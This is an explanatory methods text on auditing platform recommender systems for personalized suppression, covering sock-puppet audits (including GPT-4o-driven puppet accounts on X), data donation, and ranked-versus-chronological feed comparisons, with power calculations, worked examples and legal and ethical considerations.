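A public view count is the same for everyone who looks at it. Ibrahim and Girmay rightly note that this keeps personalization out of their measurements, but their measurements therefore also lack evidence of personalized suppression, because a view count is only a row total in the exposure table.

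Even a large study can miss the drop in total views caused by personalized suppression. Suppose TikTok had hidden every anti-Trump video from people who would have supplied 10% of the views, and nothing else had changed. Views would have fallen by 0.105 on the logarithmic scale that Ibrahim and Girmay used. The standard error of their Trump comparison was 0.47, more than four times as large.

To have an 80% chance of detecting such a change, the comparison would have needed a standard error of about 0.105 ÷ 2.8 = 0.038. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of accounts, so the sample would have had to be (0.47 ÷ 0.038)², or more than 150, times as large. That is nearly 5,800 accounts instead of 37.

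Hiding a video from one group may not lower its public view count. Suppose a recommender tests each new video on 1,000 people to determine whether to show it more widely. If a rule excludes journalists, the recommender can choose 1,000 people from everyone else, and the initial count will be the same. Collecting more view counts would not reveal the restriction. An auditor would have to observe the journalists' feeds or reproduce them with test accounts.

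## Running a sock-puppet audit

Sock puppets let an auditor see feeds normally shown only to other people. The auditor controls what each account follows, watches and likes, so they can compare accounts that differ in only one respect. The main weakness is that a puppet resembles a real user, such as a journalist, only in the ways the auditor thought to imitate.

### Creating and training the accounts

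Suppose an author suspects that X hides their posts from journalists. The auditor creates a batch of accounts in the same country, with the same settings, and waits until they have passed the platform's sign-up checks. The auditor then randomly assigns each account to act as a journalist or an ordinary reader. If the auditor assigned these roles earlier, the platform might reject more accounts from one group, and the remaining accounts would no longer be comparable.

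The simplest way to define a type of user is by whom the account follows. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* used 120 accounts on X, divided into four groups of 30. One group followed left-leaning media and politicians, one followed right-leaning ones, one followed a balanced mix and one followed nobody. The researchers did not have the accounts react to posts, because partisan accounts might engage differently with recommendations and become harder to compare.

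Accounts that only watch videos may not trigger personalization on every platform. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) first had accounts watch partisan election videos, which produced little political personalization. They then had each account search for five partisan channels and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. Judging by the videos TikTok then recommended, this worked for 17 of 20 accounts. Five more accounts with no history served as controls.

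An auditor testing for suppression needs to make the same check. If the "journalist" accounts receive the same feed as untrained ones, the platform is probably not distinguishing between them, and equal exposure to the author's posts would prove little. The check should use posts unrelated to the author, and the auditor should exclude accounts that fail it before looking at the main results.

During the test, the accounts open the same feed for the same length of time on a matched schedule. Software saves every post, its author, its position, the time and the account's response. The tool used in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) saves everything the platform sends to the browser. That could include posts the account never scrolled to, so the auditor has to define in advance which posts count as shown.

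Earlier tests can also affect later ones. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, therefore used each puppet only once. It also ran the puppets on computers inside the country.

### Running identical twins

Two identical accounts rarely receive identical feeds, as Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out. If a post has a 30% chance of reaching each of two identical accounts, the chance that exactly one of them receives it is:

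2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

A post that reaches one puppet and misses another is weak evidence of suppression. Auditors therefore run several identical accounts, or twins, of each type and test whether recommendations differ more between types than between twins. Timing also matters, because new posts appear constantly. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, kept the accounts they compared synchronized to within seconds.

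Yan and Wu ranked all pairs of accounts by how much their comment sections differed. The method they used, called analysis of similarities, gives:

R = (mean rank of pairs from different groups − mean rank of pairs from the same group) ÷ (number of pairs ÷ 2)

R is around zero if accounts from different groups differ no more than accounts from the same group, and one if every pair from different groups differs more than every pair from the same group. Nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning accounts make 136 pairs, but there are still only 17 accounts, so the significance test has to shuffle the labels of accounts, not pairs.

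The two political groups saw nearly the same comments on 65 neutral election videos, but on some videos the order differed significantly more between the groups than within them. TikTok's website shows only five or six comments on a screen, so a comment that moves from third place to thirtieth loses most of its readers. An audit that recorded only which comments were present would have missed these differences in order.

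### Publishing test posts

Most sock-puppet audits record other people's posts. To test for suppression of one author, the auditor can have that author and a control author publish posts, then check which puppets receive them. The Markup did something similar on Instagram, but its reporters checked a hashtag page rather than anyone's feed.

The control author's account should be similar to the tested author's in age, size and activity. Each author publishes, say, ten posts over two weeks. The auditor matches the posts in pairs by subject and format, and tosses a coin to decide which author publishes which version and who goes first. Every puppet follows both authors from the same day, and none likes, opens or replies to either author's posts. Otherwise, differences in follow date or engagement could explain a difference in ranking without any suppression.

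For each puppet, the auditor calculates the share of each author's posts that appeared in the For You feed. Suppose the averages are:

| | Suspect author | Control author | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist puppets | 12% | 28% | −16 points |
| Other puppets | 27% | 30% | −3 points |

effect = −16 − (−3) = −13 percentage points

This difference-in-differences calculation allows for the suspect author's posts being less appealing overall, and for journalists' feeds being more crowded.

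Ten posts measure each puppet's exposure rate much better than one. If each post independently has about a 30% chance of appearing, the difference between a puppet's two shares has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.21 ÷ 10), or about 0.205. Detecting an effect of 15 percentage points with 80% power then requires:

n per group = 2 × (2.8 × 0.205 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 29

The earlier calculation for a single post gave 118 viewers per group. A puppet that receives one of an author's posts is probably more likely to receive the next, so 60 per group would be safer. Chandio and colleagues paid Google $8 a month for each account they used on YouTube. At that price, 120 puppets would cost $960 a month, excluding computers and network addresses.

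Adding more puppets can't make up for a poorly matched control author, because the ranking model may predict that journalists will dislike the suspect author's posts. Using several control authors helps, because the auditor can calculate the effect for each one and see whether the suspect author stands out. With 19 control authors who are otherwise comparable, a suspect author who isn't restricted would still have the most negative effect one time in 20 by chance.

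The authors can also swap posts to test whether a restriction applies to the content or the account. It probably applies to the content if posts on a certain subject fail to reach journalists no matter who publishes them, and to the account if only posts by the author thought to be suppressed fail, whatever their subject.

After checking For You, each puppet should also open the chronological Following feed to confirm that the post is available and that the follow still works. If it opened Following first, X might filter the post out of For You because the puppet had already seen it.

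This design tests how the platform treats a type of user. If the platform hides the author from a list of named journalists, or identifies journalists from their phone contacts or work email addresses, the puppets will receive the posts as usual and the audit will miss the restriction.

### An audit of X with language-model puppets

The largest test of whether X responds to a user's apparent age, gender or location began on 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, and lasted 24 days. Morosini, Cen and colleagues planned to use 1,120 accounts, but only 826 got through X's verification. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* gives the number of accounts as 1,120 and reports the lower figure in an appendix.

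The researchers wrote 14 personas, each combining demographic details from the US census with a political type defined by the Pew Research Center. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a persona and a post, and used its output to determine whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post. Each account had eight daily sessions of about ten minutes each, half in For You and half in Following. Together the accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures.

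Each persona had a baseline group of accounts and three groups that each changed one signal. The researchers changed location through the account's network address, age through the birth date given at registration, and gender through the display name. The prompt stayed the same. If the persona was a man of 40, an account registered as 70 still reacted to posts as GPT-4o thought a man of 40 would. For an outcome Y, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, the effect is:

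effect = average Y with the changed signal and the same prompt − average Y with the baseline signal and the same prompt

When accounts are randomly assigned, a systematic difference between the groups must come from X's response to the signal. That difference includes any feedback, since accounts that are shown different posts also have different posts to like.

On average, the three signals (age, gender and location) made little difference. Morosini and colleagues measured how much more of each of six kinds of content appeared in For You than in Following, and tested whether each signal changed that gap. Two of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. An older age increased the gap for toxic content by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the gap for polarizing content by 1.6 points. Gender had no significant effect,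 and the other two effects were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

The results for individual personas were less uniform. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were significant, about twice the 12.6 expected by chance. For all six kinds of content, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the signals had no effect on any persona. The same change seemed to increase a kind of content for some personas and reduce it for others, so the effects canceled out in the average. If that is right, an audit that pools all users could miss personalized suppression.

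There are reasons for caution. The 826 accounts were spread over 56 combinations of persona and condition, or about 15 in each instead of the planned 20. With 15 accounts in each group, a comparison has 80% power only for differences of at least:

2.8 × √(2 ÷ 15) ≈ 1.0 standard deviation

That is a large effect. The 26 significant results are not independent, because each persona's three comparisons share a baseline group and the kinds of content overlap. Morosini and colleagues sensibly call the persona results exploratory and rely on the joint tests. Shuffling the condition labels within each persona, as Ibrahim and Girmay did with political labels, would show how often those tests give a false positive.

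The data contain one accidental placebo. For one persona, the location "changed" from California to California. Because the researchers chose network addresses by state, those accounts were effectively the same as the baseline group, so any apparent effect of location on them should be noise.

### Were left-leaning posts suppressed?

The same audit found that right-leaning posts made up a 23.3% larger share of the For You feed than of the Following feed, while the difference for left-leaning posts was not significant. For right-leaning users, however, the share of left-leaning posts was 17.0% lower in For You (95% interval: 5.5% to 28.5% lower). For left-leaning users, it was 1.4% lower, which was not significant.

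Morosini and colleagues describe this as suppression of left-leaning posts for right-leaning users. They mean suppression relative to the Following feed, which is a weaker claim than saying the platform restricted those posts. For You also includes posts from strangers, which can lower the share of left-leaning posts without removing any. Suppose 65 of the 1,000 posts in a Following feed are left-leaning, which is the average across all users. Adding 205 posts that aren't left-leaning would reduce the share from 6.5% to 5.4%, a fall of 17%.

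The interval also depends on only six right-leaning personas. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling whole personas, which tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few. The finding is good evidence that the two feeds differed for these accounts, but it doesn't show that X had a rule against left-leaning posts.

The puppets also behaved unusually. They opened the replies to 57% of posts and liked 5.8%, but followed only 13 accounts in more than 243,000 actions. Morosini and colleagues argue that the puppets don't need to imitate people faithfully, because every group of accounts for a persona behaves in the same way, so a constant bias cancels out when the groups are compared. This is a fair defense of the comparisons of age, gender and location. It would fail if X responded to those signals only for users who follow many accounts or have been active for years, since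 all the puppets were new.

*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make agents more realistic by training them on records of real users' behavior. That should help auditors estimate how much of something people see, but matched accounts matter more for finding out what the platform responds to.

### How audit design has changed the findings

Earlier audits of YouTube seem to reach conflicting conclusions. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) trained 100,000 puppets in five political categories. Each puppet watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each. The first video on the homepage then fell in the puppet's own category for 58% of the very left-wing puppets and 65.5% of the very right-wing ones.

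Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether the recommender led people to more partisan videos than they would have chosen themselves. For each of 125 real users, four bots watched the same 60 videos from the user's viewing history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three followed rules such as always playing the top recommendation. Across 1,304 runs, the videos watched by the bots that followed recommendations were less partisan on average than those in the users' histories, and the gap was widest for heavy viewers of far-right videos.

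These results are compatible because YouTube can recommend partisan videos to partisans and still recommend fewer than they would choose. A far-right channel might consider that suppression, but a recommender that favors popular videos could have the same effect without restricting the channel.

Chandio and colleagues tested how auditors' own choices affect an audit's results. The last video a puppet watched before the test affected the popularity of its recommendations more than the 32 videos used to train it. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6 million at the tenth. Two auditors who trained identical puppets could therefore disagree about whether YouTube favors popular videos because one stopped after fewer steps.

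They found no significant difference between logged-in puppets and those identified only by browser cookies, or between watching all of a video and only part of it. They recommend these shortcuts to save money, but each comparison used only four crawls per condition. The 95% interval for the effect of watching half of each video instead of a quarter was −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so a sizable effect remains possible.

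More recent audits deliberately vary how much training puppets receive. In *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak ran 18 groups of 1,000 YouTube puppets whose histories contained 0%, 25% or 50% harmful videos, and followed them for 30 rounds of recommendations. An auditor of suppression could vary the strength of the "journalist" signal in the same way. If exposure to the author fell as the signal grew stronger, chance would be a less likely explanation for the difference between groups.

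### Disappearing topics on TikTok

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) is an example of current practice. The researchers ran 68 accounts through US network addresses. Each account searched for and watched 25 videos on an interest, waited a day, then used the For You page for about an hour a day. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to determine from each video's description and transcript whether the account should watch, like and bookmark it. GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time on 350 test videos that the researchers had labeled by hand.

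In one part of the audit, 32 accounts trained on one of four divisive topics, with eight accounts per topic. They also watched cooking videos whenever TikTok offered them. Over 15 days, the accounts received these numbers of videos on their own topic:

| Topic | Videos received |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

For the last three topics, cooking videos gradually took over. Pecher and colleagues see signs of topic suppression. They argue that popularity cannot fully explain the pattern, because vaccine hashtags were about as widely used as those on US politics.

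TikTok may well demote these topics, but feedback could also produce the pattern. An account that receives no climate videos on the first day can't like any, while every cooking video it watches leads TikTok to recommend more, so a small initial shortage would grow. Hashtag totals are also a poor measure of how many suitable videos were available that week. A better audit would use a harmless control topic whose videos are as scarce as climate videos, such as beekeeping, and include some accounts that ignore cooking.

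### Signs that an audit has failed

| Problem | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked accounts | Verification prompts, or feeds that suddenly go empty | Record every loss and compare losses between groups |
| Shared network addresses | Feeds resemble each other by address more than by user type | Spread each type across addresses and check their locations |
| Passive or undertrained puppets | Trained accounts receive the same feed as untrained ones | Add searches or more videos, then repeat the check |
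| Feed drift | The result changes between the first days and later ones | Run all groups at the same time and report results by date |

Auditors need to track account losses from sign-up onward. In the X audit, 219 of the 280 planned baseline accounts survived verification, compared with 191 of the 280 planned accounts with a changed location. A chi-square test across all four conditions gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the differences could plausibly be due to chance. Morosini and colleagues argue that these failures can't bias the results because accounts within a group are interchangeable. That is less certain if X rejects accounts from network addresses it flags as suspicious, because the surviving groups might then have different kinds of address. Once the accounts were running, they lasted about equally long in each group.

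An audit that finds no personalization can be hard to interpret. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that after 224 videos, 93% of what TikTok showed one of the newspaper's puppets was about depression. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, tried to replicate this and found almost no personalization. TikTok had announced in the meantime that it would diversify its recommendations, and Aarne thinks a change to the system is the most likely cause. But the result would have been the same if TikTok had recognized the puppets and treated them differently from real users.

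Feed drift can change an audit's conclusion within days. On the first day of the X audit, left-leaning posts had a 21.7% smaller share of For You than of Following, a statistically significant gap. Over the first week, the gap was 6.2% and no longer significant. The effect of training a bot also fades. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that far-right videos had nearly disappeared from YouTube's sidebar after a bot watched about 30 moderate videos, though the homepage changed more slowly.

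Over longer periods, the platform itself changes. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reran earlier studies and found significantly different results. Its software needed changes even during that short project.

### Legal limits and harm to other users

Platforms commonly prohibit fake or automated accounts in their terms of service. In the United States, researchers often cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case about academics who wanted to create fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination. In March 2020, a federal district court held that breaking a website's terms in this way would not violate the access provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

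The ruling, which Morosini and colleagues date to 2018, concerned criminal liability under one law, so it was narrower than their description of it as allowing researchers to violate terms of service. It doesn't prevent a platform from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract, and other courts are free to disagree with a district court. The Morosini and Haroon teams both had lawyers look at their plans, which is sensible for anyone running more than a few accounts.

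Pecher and colleagues rely on Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which they read as allowing researchers to breach a platform's terms of service to study systemic risks. The article gives qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data, but it doesn't mention test accounts. It also refers to risks in the EU, while their sock puppets appeared to be in the United States. An individual author who is not a researcher could hardly rely on it.

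Even unnoticed puppets can affect other people. The recommender treats their likes and follows as signs that a post is popular, so Yan and Wu avoided both. Pecher and colleagues used likes but limited the harm by running few accounts. The effect is greatest for authors with few followers. If 120 puppets follow an author with 200 followers, they increase the author's audience by 60% and may change the reach the auditor is trying to measure.

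Test posts carry a greater risk because real users may see them. Morosini and colleagues' agents never posted, and the researchers warn that posting would require much more careful ethical oversight. Test posts should be true and harmless, so an auditor shouldn't publish false medical claims to find out whether a platform hides them. Both authors should also agree to take part.

The auditor also collects posts by people who never agreed to take part. Pecher and colleagues left creators' names out of their data where they could. In a test-post audit, the auditor can delete everyone else's posts once the puppets have passed the training check, and keep only a record of which test posts each puppet received.

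## Using real users' feeds: data donation and comparison with unranked feeds

Unlike sock puppets' feeds, real users' feeds can reflect phone contacts, work email addresses and years of reading history. They also reflect real choices, which can reverse an audit's result. In simulations from *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), users who blindly followed recommendations ended up with niche content, but users who chose what they preferred consumed less extreme content than they would have without a recommender.

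Researchers can study real feeds through data donation, in which users hand over records of what a platform showed them.

### Three ways to collect a feed

The first source is the data file that many platforms let users download. A TikTok file lists the videos a user has watched and when, so one donation can cover months. *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, paid 100 TikTok users $15 each to donate their histories, and the median history contained 46,600 different videos.

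These files vary in quality. *SILC* reports that the history includes how long the user watched each video, but *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports that watch times were missing and that lists of liked and shared videos were incomplete. X's download file is less useful for detecting suppression because it doesn't list the ordinary posts in the user's feed. It mainly covers the user's own activity and the advertisements X showed them.

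On X, researchers tend to use browser extensions, small programs that read each page as it loads. An extension can record every post, its position and the time, and can open a second feed for comparison. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) used one that saved the first 100 posts in each participant's ranked feed and the first 100 in their chronological feed.

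Extensions usually work only in desktop browsers, but many people read mostly on their phones. A desktop extension misses any post a donor sees on their phone, and that post may never appear on the desktop because X filters out posts the user has already seen. A researcher could then mistake a delivered post for a suppressed one.

Screen capture works inside phone apps. Software takes a screenshot every few seconds (every five in Stanford University's Human Screenome Project) and uses text recognition to identify the posts. This method can miss posts that the user scrolls past quickly, and a screenshot may show too little of a post to match it to the original. It also records everything else on the screen, including bank balances and private messages.

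### Consent, bystanders and blocking

Donated feeds include information about the donor's friends, who haven't agreed to share it. The safest approach is to remove other people's information before the researchers receive the data. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) built a donation site that deleted private messages and IP addresses before accepting a TikTok file. Gauthier and colleagues' extension saved posts to the participant's computer, and the participant then chose whether to upload them. The researchers' published data excluded the text of the posts and the lists of accounts that participants followed.

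A test for suppression needs even less data. On the donor's device, the software could discard everything it collects except the identifiers of posts by the authors being compared and the times when the donor used the app.

Donors may also want to share only part of their history. The donation system in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) lets them choose which platforms, kinds of data and dates to include, and stores those choices with the file. Without that record, a researcher might mistake a week the donor left out for a week when the platform showed them nothing.

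Platforms have sometimes blocked this research. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran Ad Observer, an extension that volunteers used to share the political ads they saw. Facebook said the tool broke its rules against scraping. That summer, the German group AlgorithmWatch ended a project that collected volunteers' Instagram feeds, after what it described as a threat from Facebook. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

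X has made donated feeds harder to interpret by restricting other data. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) told potential donors that X had closed its data interface, leaving researchers dependent on volunteers. Donated feeds show which posts users received, but researchers used that interface to find out which posts users could have received.

### How many people complete a donation

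Yang and colleagues invited 1,590 TikTok users who had completed a short survey to donate their TikTok data files. Donors had to request the file from TikTok and come back to upload it. Only 187 people took part in this stage, and 107 of their donations passed the researchers' checks. Donors received $5 for a viewing history and up to $16 if they added other records.

The researchers accepted only histories that covered at least 90 of the 180 days that TikTok provided. That makes sense for a study of heavy use, but in an audit of suppression the same rule would exclude occasional users, who may be the least likely to see an author's posts.

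With a browser extension, researchers don't have to wait for a data file. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), Twitter users installed an extension and answered questions about the tweets it collected, for $10 a session. About 18% of those who consented did not complete the data collection. Some chose not to use the extension, and others ran into errors, which could happen if Twitter was testing a new page layout on them.

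| Study | Starting point | Usable records | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,590 people invited | 107 | 6.7% |
| Milli and colleagues | 2,504 consents | 1,730 | 69% |
| Gauthier and colleagues, first survey | 6,043 completed surveys | 784 | 13% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Milli and colleagues recruited people who had already agreed to install software. Their 1,730 records also came from only 806 people, who could take part up to four times. Auditors who invite ordinary users should expect a rate closer to those of the other two studies.

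### Listing the posts each donor could have received

A donated feed shows what the platform delivered but not what it withheld. If an author's post is missing from a donor's record, perhaps the donor doesn't follow the author, or perhaps the author posted nothing that week. The remedy is to list the posts that each donor could have received:

1. Record which accounts the donor follows.
2. Collect everything those accounts posted during the study, as it appears, because authors may delete posts later.
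3. Remove posts the donor could not have received, such as those that had already expired when the donor next opened the app.
4. Mark each remaining post as shown or not shown.

The list can't sensibly cover strangers' posts, because almost any post on the platform could have been a candidate. This makes the method a poor fit for TikTok, where most videos come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

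Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, applied this idea to 463 volunteers, most of them presumably French. An extension recorded the tweets on the volunteers' screens, and Twitter's data interface supplied the number of tweets that the accounts they followed had published. For any group of followed accounts, the researchers calculated:

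amplification = (share of the group's posts shown ÷ share of all followed accounts' posts shown − 1) × 100%

If a donor saw 15% of all posts from the accounts they followed but 12% of one outlet's posts, the outlet's amplification would be 12 ÷ 15 − 1 = −20%.

The volunteers joined after hearing about the project in newspapers, on the radio or through advertisements, and the extension covered only desktop use. Bouchaud and colleagues did not claim that the findings applied to all of Twitter.

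### A worked example with 200 donors

Suppose 200 donors follow a news outlet that posts 50 times in a week, and every donor could have received every post. That gives 200 × 50 = 10,000 opportunities for exposure. The donors' records contain 1,200 exposures, so the exposure rate is 12%. The same donors also follow a similar outlet that posts 50 times that week, and its exposure rate is 24%. The first outlet's rate is half as high, or 12 percentage points lower.

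The 10,000 opportunities are not independent. A donor who opens the app constantly may see 30 of the outlet's posts, and another may see none. Donors are the independent units, so the researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling them, a method called bootstrapping. The researcher draws 200 donors at random from the original 200, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates the difference between the outlets in this sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval.

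Suppose the difference between the two outlets has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across donors. The standard error is 30 ÷ √200, or about 2.1 points, and the interval runs from about −16 to −8. Treating every opportunity as independent would give a much narrower interval, from about −13 to −11.

Resampling donors treats the 50 posts as fixed. If one of the second outlet's posts went viral and reached all 200 donors, that post alone would account for two of the outlet's 24 percentage points. The researcher should therefore resample the posts too, or at least check that no single post accounts for the gap.

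Even a precisely measured gap could reflect the donors' interests. Donated records that include likes or viewing times can help test this. If donors respond equally to posts from both outlets but see one outlet's posts half as often, a lack of interest becomes a weaker explanation. It remains possible, because the platform may have shown each donor only the posts from that outlet that they were most likely to enjoy.

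### Why donation rarely works for small authors

Suppose researchers recruit a random panel of 5,000 people on a platform with 100 million users. For an author with 10,000 followers, the expected number of followers in the panel is:

5,000 × 10,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.5

There is a 61% chance that the panel contains none of the author's followers. The panel would need about 1.2 million people to include 118 of them, the number needed in each group for the earlier test of a single post. For a panel of the original size to supply the 200 donors in the worked example, an outlet would need about four million followers.

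Bouchaud and colleagues had a version of this problem because their participants followed 182,000 different accounts, too many to track. They collected publication counts only for the 42,000 accounts that at least two participants followed. These accounts produced 90.2% of the displayed tweets from followed accounts, but the restriction excluded more than three-quarters of the accounts, and probably most small authors.

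An author can solve the coverage problem by recruiting donors from their own followers, but how they invite them can bias the result. Suppose a platform hides an author from half of their followers and shows the other half 40% of the posts. The true exposure rate is 20%. If the author invites donors in a post, only followers from the second half can see the invitation, so the donors' records will show a rate of about 40% and no sign of suppression. Inviting followers by email or direct message avoids this bias.

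The most loyal followers are still the most likely to accept an invitation to join the panel. A ranked feed probably shows them more of the author's posts than it shows other followers, so the author would look better treated than a control author whose fans did not volunteer. Limiting the panel to people who follow both authors, and having someone other than the authors invite them, should reduce this bias.

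Small groups remain hard to study even with data donation. If an author has 100 journalists among their followers and 6.7% of them complete a donation, the audit will have records from about seven journalists. Asking all 100 a few questions may produce more useful evidence.

### Comparing ranked and chronological feeds

Researchers can also compare ranked feeds with chronological ones. The usual measure is the amplification ratio:

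amplification = (exposure rate in ranked feeds ÷ exposure rate in chronological feeds − 1) × 100%

Zero means the post or author reached the same proportion of users in both kinds of feed, 100% means twice the proportion, and −50% means half. Outside researchers often have only a sample from each feed, so they use the author's share of the posts instead of the exposure rate.

Twitter ran the largest comparison of this kind. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it randomly assigned 1% of its users to keep a chronological timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. According to The Conversation, the control group had 11,617,373 users and the ranked group had 46,470,596. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

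If a politician's tweets reached 400,000 users with ranked feeds and 50,000 with chronological feeds, for example, the calculation would be:

(400,000 ÷ 46,470,596) ÷ (50,000 ÷ 11,617,373) − 1 = 100%

The study covered tweets by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than its left-wing counterpart. In Germany, the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In the United Kingdom, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%.

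But when Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, they found no significant association between amplification and party. Both results can be true because politicians in the same party may reach the same people. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 users in chronological feeds and 200 in an equal number of ranked feeds, an amplification of 100%. If the first party's politicians share an audience in chronological feeds but reach different people in ranked ones, the party's combined reach rises from 100 to 400, or by 300%. If the second party's politicians reach different people in chronological feeds but the same people in ranked ones, its combined reach stays at 200. Some of the politicians in the study had amplification below zero, while others reached 400%, and a party's figure can't show whether Twitter suppressed any particular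 one.

The experiment assigned people to groups at random, but the groups still affected each other. People with ranked timelines shared tweets that then appeared in the control group's timelines, which probably reduced the measured differences.

Zero is also a doubtful dividing line between promotion and suppression here. Milli and colleagues note that people spent more time on Twitter with the ranked timeline. If they saw 50% more tweets, a party could have gained substantial reach without increasing its share of the timeline. The Canadian Liberals' share might therefore have fallen even though their reach rose 43%.

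### Comparing both feeds for the same person

Milli and colleagues made the comparison without Twitter's help. In February 2023, their extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's ranked timeline while an overlay hid them from the participant. The researchers used Twitter's data interface to get the ten latest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They then showed the participant both sets in random order.

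Ranking favored angry and partisan tweets. Participants perceived tweet authors as angrier in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one, by 0.47 standard deviations on average. Tweets hostile to the participant's political opponents or to the participant's own side were also more common. Participants liked the political tweets in the ranked timeline less, rating them 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological timeline.

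An earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), also counted how often individual accounts appeared:

| Account | Chronological | Ranked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 532 | 14 | −97% |
| The New York Times | 529 | 135 | −74% |
| Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 | +819% |

Musk gained far more appearances than any other account. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. The size of the increase makes such a boost plausible, though he also had an enormous following and many people were talking about him.

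Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X a few months later, in the summer of 2023. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to the ranked or chronological feed, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. For the analysis of posts, 784 participants ran the extension after the first survey and 599 after the last.

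News organizations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds but 11.3% in the ranked ones, a fall of 58%. Conservative and liberal outlets each lost over half of their share, so the drop doesn't look like a penalty on one side's news. Posts from political activists were 27% more common in the ranked feeds. Conservative posts of all kinds were about 20% more common there, and liberal ones 3%. The researchers clustered their standard errors by respondent, which avoids treating each person's posts as independent.

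### When a side gains but its authors lose followers' attention

Researchers can get different answers about suppression depending on whether they include posts from strangers. In Milli and colleagues' data, right-leaning tweets made up about 8% of the political tweets in left-leaning users' chronological timelines and 16% in their ranked ones. That seems to rule out suppression of right-leaning tweets for these users.

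Bouchaud and colleagues counted only tweets from accounts that participants followed, and found that ranking reduced the visibility of right-leaning accounts by 31% (95% interval: 20% to 46%) among left and center-left participants. Yet in these participants' timelines, far-right tweets were 3.7 times as common among tweets from accounts they did not follow as among tweets from accounts they followed.

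The studies took place in different countries, so their figures can't simply be combined. But they show how ranking could expose left-leaning users to more right-leaning posts while hiding the right-leaning authors they follow. An author who complains of lost reach among existing followers needs a measure limited to posts from accounts that users follow, because a count of all posts from the author's political side could hide the loss.

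Bouchaud and colleagues' finding is close to personalized suppression, because the effect depended on the viewer's politics. A model that predicted less engagement with opponents' tweets would produce this effect without a rule against anyone. The pattern reversed for the 33 center-right participants, whose timelines showed them less from accounts they agreed with. That doesn't fit the simple explanation that ranking shows people more of their own side, though the group was small.

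### Why a chronological feed is not neutral

Critics object that chronological feeds reward frequent posting. Suppose a reader follows a news outlet that posts 50 times a day and 50 friends who each post once. The outlet supplies half of the posts in a chronological feed. If a ranked feed shows five posts from the outlet for every 45 from friends, the outlet's share falls from 50% to 10%, an amplification of −80%. But many readers would prefer that feed, and the outlet still appears more than five times as often as the average friend (5 ÷ 0.9).

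Milli and colleagues think news outlets probably lost so much visibility in their study because they post often. Bouchaud and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Accounts that averaged more than ten tweets a day appeared 22% less than expected from their output, and those that averaged fewer than 1.4 a week appeared 162% more. Listing possible exposures doesn't remove the problem, because each extra post adds a possible exposure without adding to the reader's time. A fair test compares accounts that post about equally often. Gauthier and colleagues' figure of 58% therefore shows how much less news people saw, but not whether the cause was a penalty on news or a limit on prolific accounts.

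The time of collection also affects which authors appear in a chronological sample. The median tweet was 92 minutes old in Milli and colleagues' chronological samples and about 15 hours old in their ranked samples. An author who posts at breakfast could therefore be missing from a chronological sample taken at dinner, even if their followers saw the post that morning. Collecting samples throughout the day reduces this error.

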